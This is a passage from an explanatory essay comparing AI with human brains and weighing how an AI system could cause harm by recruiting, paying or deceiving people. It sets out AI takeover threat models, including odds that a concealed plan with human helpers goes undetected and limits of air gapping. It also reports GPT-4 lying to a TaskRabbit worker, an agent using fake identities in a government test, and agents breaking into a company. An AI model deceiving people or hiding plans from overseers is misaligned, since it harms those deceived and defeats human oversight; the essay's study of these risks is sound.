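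Analog components vary, however, and a network that learns on one chip adapts to that chip's peculiarities. Its weights won't work properly on another chip, so the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. Hinton calls this "mortal computation", and brains do it too. Backpropagation works poorly on such chips because it needs an exact description of what each component does, which nobody has. Hinton has proposed an alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, in which a network sees both real and false examples. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones, so no error signal has to travel backwards. A new chip can still learn from an old one by imitating its outputs, much as a pupil learns from a teacher.

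Engineers might be able to combine low energy use with the ability to copy trained models. In *Hinton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension (2023) expects that engineers could scan a trained analog chip, make an approximate copy and correct the differences by having the copy imitate the original. The writer also thinks that chips that do calculations where they store the weights would give most of the benefit anyway, since moving data accounts for most of the cost of today's parallel chips. A commenter on the post doubts that buyers would give up the ability to duplicate a trained model unless mortal chips were several orders of magnitude cheaper. So far, companies that build leading models have chosen to pay for the extra electricity that digital chips use.

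### Forty seconds or 13,000 years

To put numbers on the comparison that Bengio draws between machines and human language, take a model with a trillion weights and store each one in 16 bits. That makes 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A data-centre link that carries 400 gigabits per second can send them in

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 40 seconds

People speak faster than the "few bits per second" in Bengio's version. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, put the rate of speech at about 39 bits per second. They compared 17 languages, in which each syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. Five bits is the information needed to pick one syllable out of 32 equally likely ones. Multiplying the bits per syllable by the number of syllables spoken per second gives nearly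 the same result for every language. At that rate, the trillion weights would take

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 39 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds

or about 13,000 years. The link is ten billion times faster, which fits Hinton's claim that digital copies share information billions of times more efficiently than people do.

The arithmetic is correct, but it greatly overstates the machines' advantage because most of those bits are not knowledge. A network with random weights takes up just as many bits and contains no knowledge. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton counts about one bit per connection, and that change alone would cut the 13,000 years to about 800.

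The receiver also has most of the knowledge already. Suppose one of two identical copies of a model studies a 100,000-word book. A person could read the book aloud in about 11 hours, conveying about 1.5 million bits at 39 bits per second. The copy would send a change for every weight, which would take ten million times as many bits but would convey at most what the book contains. It is therefore fairer to compare the copy's 40 seconds with the person's 11 hours, which makes the machine about a thousand times faster.

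The gap widens with more participants. If a thousand people each read a different book aloud to all the others, everyone would need about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time listening. A thousand copies of a model could average the changes to their weights in about 80 seconds, because in the usual method each copy sends and receives only about twice the size of its weights, however many copies there are. Learning the books well would take many rounds of averaging, but still much less than five years.

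A sentence can also convey more than its bit count suggests. "Try it with the signs reversed" has seven syllables, so it carries roughly 35 to 56 bits, but it could save a mathematician a week because she already knows how to do everything it implies. *How the Probabilistic Structure of Grammatical Context Shapes Speech* also cautions in its introduction that information theory describes codes made of discrete symbols that don't depend on earlier ones, and that human speech doesn't seem to work like this.

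People don't learn only through language. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits per second. At that rate, 1.6 × 10¹³ bits would arrive in about four and a half hours. They put the throughput of human behaviour at only 10 bits per second, but that figure counts only the choices that affect the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, in which pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. People have no way to pass on their experience at anything like the rate they take it in.

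### Bostrom's list

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom listed further advantages a digital mind could have. His figures for neurons and chips are still roughly correct. The last column of the table contains a judgement of how far each advantage exists today.

| Advantage | Brain | Digital system | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of parts | Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second | Chips run at about 2 billion cycles a second | Exists, but thinking speeds up far less |
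| Speed of signals | Up to about 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light | Exists |
| Copying a trained worker | About two decades to raise and educate another | Minutes | Exists |
| Memory | A few items in mind at once | Whole books | Exists within a session |
| Editing | Slow, through learning | Developers can save, change and restore weights | Crude editing exists, precise editing needs progress |
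| Room to grow | Must fit in a skull | Can fill a building | Exists, but the benefit of extra size is uncertain |
| Pooling experience | Language | Averaging weight changes | Exists in training, not among agents at work |

Chips run about ten million times as fast as neurons fire, but AI's advantage in thinking speed is much smaller because a large model needs billions of calculations for each word and produces its words one after another. In METR's tests, agents usually finished tasks several times faster than people, which is still a big advantage.

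Work that AI can't speed up limits the benefit further. If AI does a share p of a job s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job gets only about nine times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than ten times faster. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Some delays have nothing to do with staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the example of learning what a drug does over decades of use.

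Faster thinking can't replace missing data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* uses the example of someone who has three siblings and reveals that the first is male and the second female. However intelligent a system is, it can't determine the third sibling's sex from that information and would have to ask.

Copying is the most certain of these advantages. Each surgeon has to be trained separately, but every copy of a trained model has its skills from the start. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Once a company has a model with this skill, it can run as many copies as it has chips for.

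Companies already run copies in large numbers. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) gives the figure as "over 30,000". Anthropic supplied the figure itself, and an agent isn't equivalent to an employee, since some may be doing a few minutes' work and several may be working on parts of one job.

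According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's account, Claude agents in an AI safety research project closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents used 800 hours of computing, which cost around $18,000, or about $22 an hour. If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as many hours. The result is weak evidence that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour, but good evidence that a company can buy many research hours at short notice, at least for problems where a score shows whether an idea worked.

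*Will machines ever be intelligent?*, a podcast conversation about AI and brains with Burger, Ahmad and Fusi, includes an example of machines' better memory. Fusi, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, says he could tell a language model a silly password, read it the whole *Odyssey* and then ask for the password, and the model would produce it. A person would probably have forgotten it by then. But the model keeps the password only while it is in the text being processed. Unless somebody saves it or uses it in training, the next session starts without it.

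Developers can also edit a model in ways that nobody can edit a person. They can save its weights before an experiment and restore them if the experiment goes wrong, or retrain one copy and compare it with another. But they mostly can't find the weights responsible for a single skill or belief and change only that. Being able to edit and copy a model also helps people control it. A safety team can run thousands of tests on identical copies of a model, which an employer can't do with a job applicant. Once weights leak, however, copying makes control harder, because deleting the original doesn't remove the leaked copies.

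The last item on Bostrom's list is size. The skull limits the size of a human brain, but a company can keep adding chips to a computer as long as it can get them and power them. Debates about this often focus on energy. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that even if computers never became more efficient than brains, developers could overcome the limit by spending more on hardware and electricity. Developers could build a bigger machine this way, but Bostrom's list doesn't establish how much cleverer it would be.

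### What brains still do better

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) lists this as a textbook figure, along with 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. In the Microsoft podcast, Subutai Ahmad of Numenta, a company that applies neuroscience to AI, says the neocortex has about 70 trillion synapses and uses about 12 watts. He treats a synapse as roughly equivalent to a weight, and estimates that a model with 70 trillion weights would need about a megawatt on the most efficient chips available, which is more than 80,000 times as much power. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,150 kilowatt-hours in its first 18 years, which a one-megawatt computer uses in a little over three hours.

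The comparison is rough because nobody knows whether a synapse and a weight do equivalent work, and a large computer can answer many people at once. Fusi also finds such efficiency figures troubling because brains and language models do such different kinds of computation. Ahmad himself says that language models contain more knowledge than any human has. Still, a difference of this size is unlikely to come from the choice of units alone.

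Ahmad attributes much of the brain's efficiency to sparsity. At any moment only about 1% of neurons are active, and about 1% of the possible connections between them exist, so the brain uses about one in 10,000 of the possible paths. A standard language model compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Some newer models are closer to the brain in that they use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion, or 3%, for each token.

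Physics would allow machines much more efficient than brains. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Does a label survive the loop?* calculates that at this minimum, 20 watts would be enough to rewrite one bit at every synapse at least 7 million times per second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second. The limit ignores the energy needed to move signals, so no real machine would get close to it.

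The energy gap between digital systems and brains matters less for risk than it seems to. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt costs $100 an hour, about what some firms pay a consultant. A company could therefore still run one such system, though inefficiency limits how many it can run.

Children also seem to learn from much less data. Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for eight hours every day would hear about 470 million words by the age of 18. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 20,000 times as many. But if sensory data counts, children receive more data than the models. At Zheng and Meister's billion bits per second, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day takes in about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits by the age of four. That is about 250 times as much as Llama 3's training text, which comes to about 2.5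 × 10¹⁴ bits at 17 bits per token. Evolution has also given the child a head start. Children certainly learn more from each word, but it is much less clear that they learn more from each bit of data.

Brains have a clearer advantage in continual learning. Burger, who leads Microsoft Research, describes someone who repairs an uneven basement step. They nearly fall the first time they go down afterwards, but by the fourth time they don't notice the step. The brain has updated one detail without disturbing anything else. Ahmad cites a study of adult mice in which about 30% of the synapses in one part of the brain disappeared every four days and new ones replaced them. Most of the turnover was among weak synapses, while the strong ones stayed. He thinks the brain constantly makes tentative connections in case a pattern recurs, then drops the ones it doesn't need.

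Companies usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it. An agent can keep notes, but notes are a poor substitute for practice. In 2025, researchers at MIT built SEAL, a system in which a language model reads a new passage, writes its own training examples and updates its weights with them. This raised its score on questions about the passages from about 33% to 47%. But as it learned more passages, it got worse on earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The experiment shows that a model can help with its own continual learning, but not that it can do so reliably for months.

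Brains are also better at controlling a body. During the podcast, Ahmad noted that a person can reach under a table they have never touched and find its lower surface without looking. Recordings can't fully teach this skill, because each movement changes what a person senses next, and a recording doesn't show what a learner would sense after moving differently. Ahmad says that learning it requires at least a simulated environment. He also speculates that engineers could one day build a superintelligent system by connecting billions of artificial versions of the brain's cortical columns, the small, similar circuits that make up the neocortex. That would require new learning algorithms and perhaps new hardware, so it is not evidence about what current methods will achieve.

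### What limits a workforce of copies

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes some of the chips a company also needs to train new models and serve customers. If the company gets a model to run on a tenth of the chips, it can put ten times as many copies to work on the same hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists shortages of chips and energy among the things that could stall progress, though the company considers this unlikely, The Decoder reports.

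Large groups also have to coordinate. Among 30,000 agents there are about 450 million possible pairs, so they can't all consult each other, and someone has to divide up the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 study by researchers at Google and MIT, found that a team of agents with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. More copies therefore help most with work that can be split into separate parts. Agents can work together, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Bostrom expected copies to coordinate well because they would share the same goals, but they would still have to keep each other informed.

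Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. If three people each miss a certain kind of software fault 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. Three copies of one model may miss it for the same reason, so all three could still miss it nearly 10% of the time. Giving the copies different instructions helps if they fail by chance, but not if the model never learned to recognise the fault. A person who finds such a weakness can exploit it in every copy.

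People struggle to check so much work. Raj reports that an automatic monitor examines every action by Anthropic's agents before it happens. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and people see about 50 of them. That may be a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it means the safety of a huge AI workforce depends mostly on other software, which may have its own blind spots.

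Pooled learning is the advantage that would change most with further progress. Thirty thousand agents working around the clock put in 720,000 hours a day, as many as 360 people work in a year. Today most of that experience is lost when a session ends, unless the company saves it and uses it to train a later model. If someone solves continual learning and combines it with averaging, every copy could start the next morning with what all the others had learned. Copies already pool what they learn during training, like the thousand students in Hinton's example, but nobody has yet shown that they can keep doing so while they work.

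## Why a system can be dangerous without surpassing people at everything

AI systems can recall more facts than any person, but they still can't learn on the job as people do or control a body as well. Bengio argues from three premises that they could seriously threaten humanity before they catch up. To cause a particular harm, a system needs only enough skill at each step of one route to it. AI systems are much better at some kinds of work than at others, so they could reach the level that a route requires long before they match people at everything. And if a system can't do one of the steps, it may be able to get a person to do it.

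A system needs much less ability to be dangerous than to surpass people at everything. To be dangerous, it needs only one harmful plan in which it, or someone working for it, can do every step, and it doesn't have to do those steps better than the best person. A burglar who can open one window can rob a homeowner who is fitter, cleverer and better educated.

Not every narrow skill is dangerous. Chess programs have been far better than any person for about twenty years without threatening anyone. Bengio says that specialised systems are much safer than general ones because they lack a broad understanding of the world and people. He worries about systems that combine several dangerous skills with a command of language, which gives them access to people.

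People who make this argument also claim that a harmful route exists without describing one. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, admitted that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses the scenarios as science fiction. Critics can fairly ask for details, since a vague plan may contain an impossible step, but nobody can responsibly publish a complete plan, because it would help someone carry it out.

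### The comparison with a virus

Bengio gives the example of a virus, which has no intelligence but which he says could destroy humanity. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, so something does not have to be smarter than people to kill a great many of them.

The comparison with viruses is a much weaker guide to AI. A virus is extremely good at one thing, copying itself in a host's cells, because it evolved to do so over a very long time. It needs no plan, money or helpers. An AI system can't infect anyone, so it would have to do damage by planning, which takes intelligence, or by getting somebody to make a virus, which takes a laboratory. Something can be deadly while lacking most human skills, but that doesn't show whether AI has the particular skills it would need.

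A virus's lack of intelligence also limits the harm it can do. Smallpox didn't change how it spread when health workers began to vaccinate everyone around each new case, and by 1980 it was gone. An AI system might notice what defenders were doing and try something else. But a plan leaves traces that defenders can find in advance, such as a purchase or a message, while a new virus may give no warning.

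### How people could fill the gaps

An AI system might persuade people to help it, as the leader of a cult does. Bengio notes that some people believe conspiracy theories with far more conviction than the evidence justifies. He thinks a system could use conversation to form an emotional bond with someone and then influence what they do. Someone influenced in this way might not care that they are helping a machine.

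Other people would help an AI system for money, without knowing who was paying. Bengio's example is organised crime, but most useful helpers needn't be criminals. Strangers arrange plenty of ordinary work by email and pay for it by bank transfer. Couriers and freelance programmers may never meet their clients, and few would ask for proof that a client is human.

A system could also deceive people about what their work is for, so an accountant might think she is moving money for a charity. Agents have already tried to deceive strangers. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one agent used fake identities while trying to put malicious code into an open-source project.

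Some people would help a system without being persuaded or deceived because they already want what it offers. Bengio says a system might be hard to switch off partly because people who depend on its services may resist. In cases of misuse, a person has the harmful goal instead, and the AI system supplies the skills they lack. CityNews reports that when researchers at RAND, an American think tank, outlined a catastrophe with biological weapons, they still imagined people overseeing and carrying out the attack.

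Because people can do so much for a system, Bengio doubts that disconnecting it from the internet would be enough to contain it. This precaution, known as air gapping, prevents a system from sending emails or breaking into a server. But for the system to be useful, its operators must still talk to it and read its answers, so it could influence them, or write a plan or program that they take out of the room themselves.

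Bengio accepts air gapping as one safeguard among several. It would reduce the number of people who might help the system. A dozen trained operators who expect manipulation are much harder to persuade than hundreds of millions of customers, a few of whom will be lonely or greedy. But companies make money by giving customers access, and air gapping works only if everyone with a copy of the weights uses it.

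In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan took over large parts of the world by using words to get millions of others to fight for them, not by winning fights in person. Ord concludes that an AI system wouldn't need robots if it could entice or coerce people to act for it.

This is good evidence that one mind can gain enormous power with hardly any physical strength of its own. But Ord's examples are people who succeeded, and many more would-be dictators have failed. Hitler himself went to prison after a failed coup in 1923. Dictators also appear in public, hand out jobs and build loyal parties and armies over years. An AI system could do some of this through a human front man, although he might decide to keep the power for himself.

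### The chance that someone talks

The main objection to this argument is that a plan fails if any essential step fails, and each extra helper might expose it. According to CityNews, RAND concluded that AI can't currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards. A system could excel at every other part of such a plan and still fail, though RAND warned that this could change if militaries made AI part of the decision to use these weapons.

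If each of n helpers independently has a chance q of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody reports it is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance that each helper reports | Chance that none of 50 helpers does | Helpers needed before exposure is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 14 |
| 1% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 693 |

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on q, the chance that a helper reports the plan, which in turn depends on how much of it the helper sees. A q of 5% seems low for people who know they are helping to kill on a huge scale, but 0.1% seems more realistic for people who translate a leaflet, rent a storage unit or write fifty lines of code, because they have nothing to report. Ordinary companies routinely divide up work like this without trying to hide anything.

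It is hard to make every part of a plan look harmless, because someone has to put the fragments together. Suppose an AI system relies on 50 human helpers. Of these, 48 see only harmless fragments and each have a 0.1% chance of reporting the plan, while the other two do suspicious work and each have a 20% chance. The chance that nobody reports the plan is then 0.999⁴⁸ × 0.8², or 61%, and nearly all the risk comes from those two people. If the system could do their work itself, the chance would rise to 95%. A system that is good at the incriminating parts of a plan can therefore leave the rest to people.

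The formula's assumption of independence may also be wrong. A bank that investigates one suspicious payment could find all fifty helpers at once, and news of a similar plot would make everyone more suspicious. But if only one report in ten led to an investigation, a 5% chance of reporting would in effect be 0.5%, and the plan would have a 78% chance of going undiscovered.

Helpers can also ruin a plan by failing at their tasks. If a plan has ten steps, each with one helper who succeeds 80% of the time, all ten steps succeed only 11% of the time. Adding a backup helper for each step raises this to 66% but doubles the number of people who might reveal the plan. If each person has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that the plan works and stays secret rises from 6% to 24%. With a third helper for each step, it falls to 20%, because the added risk of exposure outweighs the gain in reliability.

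Some routes to power don't require secrecy. The dictators Ord cites recruited most of their followers openly. If people campaigned in public for an AI system to run a company or a ministry, there would be no conspiracy to expose. The objection is strong against secret plots, especially those with physical steps that look suspicious, but it doesn't apply to power that people knowingly hand over.

### Tests of network attacks

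A system needs fewer helpers if it can do more by itself. Breaking into computers doesn't require a body, and AI systems have improved at it very quickly. AISI measures this ability with "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that models try to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. No one defended either network, and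 setting off alarms carried no penalty.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, it announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

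Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limitations. Zero Energy was small and had no real users. It had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, and a set-up mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. But AISI thinks the models could have done better with a bigger budget or a human partner.

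The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

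*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A model can therefore get better at hacking without getting better at avoiding detection, which it would need to do on a network with good defenders.

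Companies can block some attacks by monitoring how customers use their models, but this doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two such models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027, so defenders will have only a short time to prepare.

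### Tests in the laboratory

Biology is a better test of whether people can supply what an AI system lacks, because someone has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters.

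Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it got that far. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped a little, or not at all, but they probably didn't turn novices into experts.

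One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising rather than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The 2026 models they tested were more accurate, so the trial is a poor guide to current systems, although better advice can't give someone manual skill.

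Novices may also make poor use of good advice. On a test of practical virology problems, human experts averaged 22%, novices with AI help 28%, and the latest models without human help 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices may have used weaker models, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that a person who can't tell good answers from bad ones fails to benefit from much of a model's ability.

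This complicates Bengio's argument that people can fill the gaps. Novices can do the physical work but are poor helpers. Experienced scientists would notice more of a model's mistakes, but they would also be more likely to recognise what the work was for and report it. A system that needs skilled helpers is therefore more likely to be exposed than one that can use anybody.

In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced an AISI report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which made the stronger claim that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. The claim may be true of easier tasks. In the trial, 69% of people with AI learned to keep cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of those without it, though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

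Hong and colleagues also made the work easier than it would be in reality. They provided a working laboratory and the materials, and they treated the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Someone starting from nothing would face more obstacles, including suppliers who might ask questions. Written tests leave out other difficulties. In November, OpenAI introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, partly because the neat images in scientific papers may hide how ambiguous everyday results are.

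### Tests of self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself to new computers would be more like Bengio's virus, and it might survive even if its owners deleted the original. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills this would take, such as getting computing power, copying weights and keeping the copies running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models it tested weren't yet a credible threat.

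According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI's December 2025 report again found early signs of skills linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Both results are now old, and time horizons have grown so much since Claude 3.7 Sonnet that current models would probably do much better. But passing separate tests is easier than completing the whole sequence while someone is trying to stop it.

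Large models also have far fewer places to spread than a virus does. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights needs at least 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips to fit in memory, or four if someone compresses each weight to 4 bits. Most chips of this kind are in data centres, whose owners have good reason to watch for unexpected use. A system could rent chips instead, but it might need a person to show a passport to open the account.

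### Robots and the need for people

Robots could eventually replace human helpers in physical work, and in some laboratories they already do. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where the model designed more than 36,000 experiments and robots ran them. In six months, the project reduced the cost of making a protein by 40% compared with the previous best result. But Buntz (2026) explains in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that people chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients.

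Hiring a robotic laboratory wouldn't remove the risk of exposure either, because one company could see the whole order, whereas many separate helpers would each see only a fragment. The company would also have staff and records, and it could refuse suspicious work.

Most laboratories are far less automated. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less with experiments. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents but only 1% in hands-on laboratory work. The survey measured commercial value rather than what robots can do. Outside laboratories, too, robots work best in places people have arranged for them,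 such as factories, and do much worse at varied work in unfamiliar places.

Slow progress in robotics gives people some protection. A system whose goal required it to keep running would need people to operate power stations, make chips and repair data centres, so killing them would soon shut it down. It would have a reason to keep people alive until robots could do this work, which makes sudden extinction less likely in the near future. But it wouldn't have a reason to leave people in charge. This protection also wouldn't work against a system whose goal didn't depend on its own survival, or against a person who used AI to kill and didn't care what happened afterwards.

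## Experiments on whether AI can persuade, pay or recruit people

Bengio expects that some people would act for an AI system because it had persuaded, paid or deceived them. Researchers have tested parts of this claim since 2023, sometimes with thousands of participants. In 2026, a website opened where AI agents can advertise jobs for people.

### The worker and the CAPTCHA

Early in 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release. In one test, the model had to get help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. According to OpenAI's account, which Cox quoted in Vice, the worker jokingly asked whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was one and invent an excuse, then replied that it had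 a "vision impairment". The worker then solved the puzzle.

*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a hostile blog post by a self-described layperson who read ARC's six-page record, points out that ARC provided the means to pay the worker. So GPT-4 didn't have to earn or steal any money. According to OpenAI, the model came up with the excuse. The test is decent evidence that in 2023 a language model could produce a believable lie at the right moment. But it involved only one worker and one small job, so it can't show how often such a lie would work.

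The story became the standard example of AI deceiving people, probably because it is short and easy to retell. The AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* page lists the worker as harmed in an incident, although the incident was a test. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, on the same blog, quotes a retelling that calls the hiring and the lie "maybe most frightening" of GPT-4's behaviours, and criticises the retelling for covering them in a few lines. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the test is mostly of historical interest.

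People discussing AI persuasion often conflate four things an AI system might do: change someone's opinion, get them to act once, get them to keep acting, or get them to do something they would refuse if they understood it. The CAPTCHA exercise may be an example of the fourth. The worker's question suggests that the answer mattered, but nobody knows whether a truthful answer would have led them to turn the job down. Bengio's argument depends much more on what people will do than on what they think, but most experiments have measured opinions.

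### Changing an opinion

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, an effect they could still detect two months later. In 2026 Costello and others found that language models can also persuade people to adopt such beliefs, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

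In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the political persuasiveness of 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated the statements again. Averaged across versions of the test, the models moved opinion 9.4 points towards their side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move it 15.9 points. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

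In this study, giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting personal data. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Instructing the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The team also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose the replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the biggest models would therefore do little to limit persuasion.

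An automated checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. One explanation is that a model that has to produce many claims soon runs out of good ones. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the team told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

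### Debaters and canvassers

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots can change people's opinions, but no more than a good advertisement can. In the first experiment, 5,198 people either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, or watched something unrelated. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. More than half of each effect remained after five weeks. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

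*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found that they changed opinions more than campaign advertisements did.

The June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with much stronger human opponents. It covers four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants exchanged typed messages with either a person or a leading AI model, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In three of the experiments, the team measured changes in opinion on British political issues.

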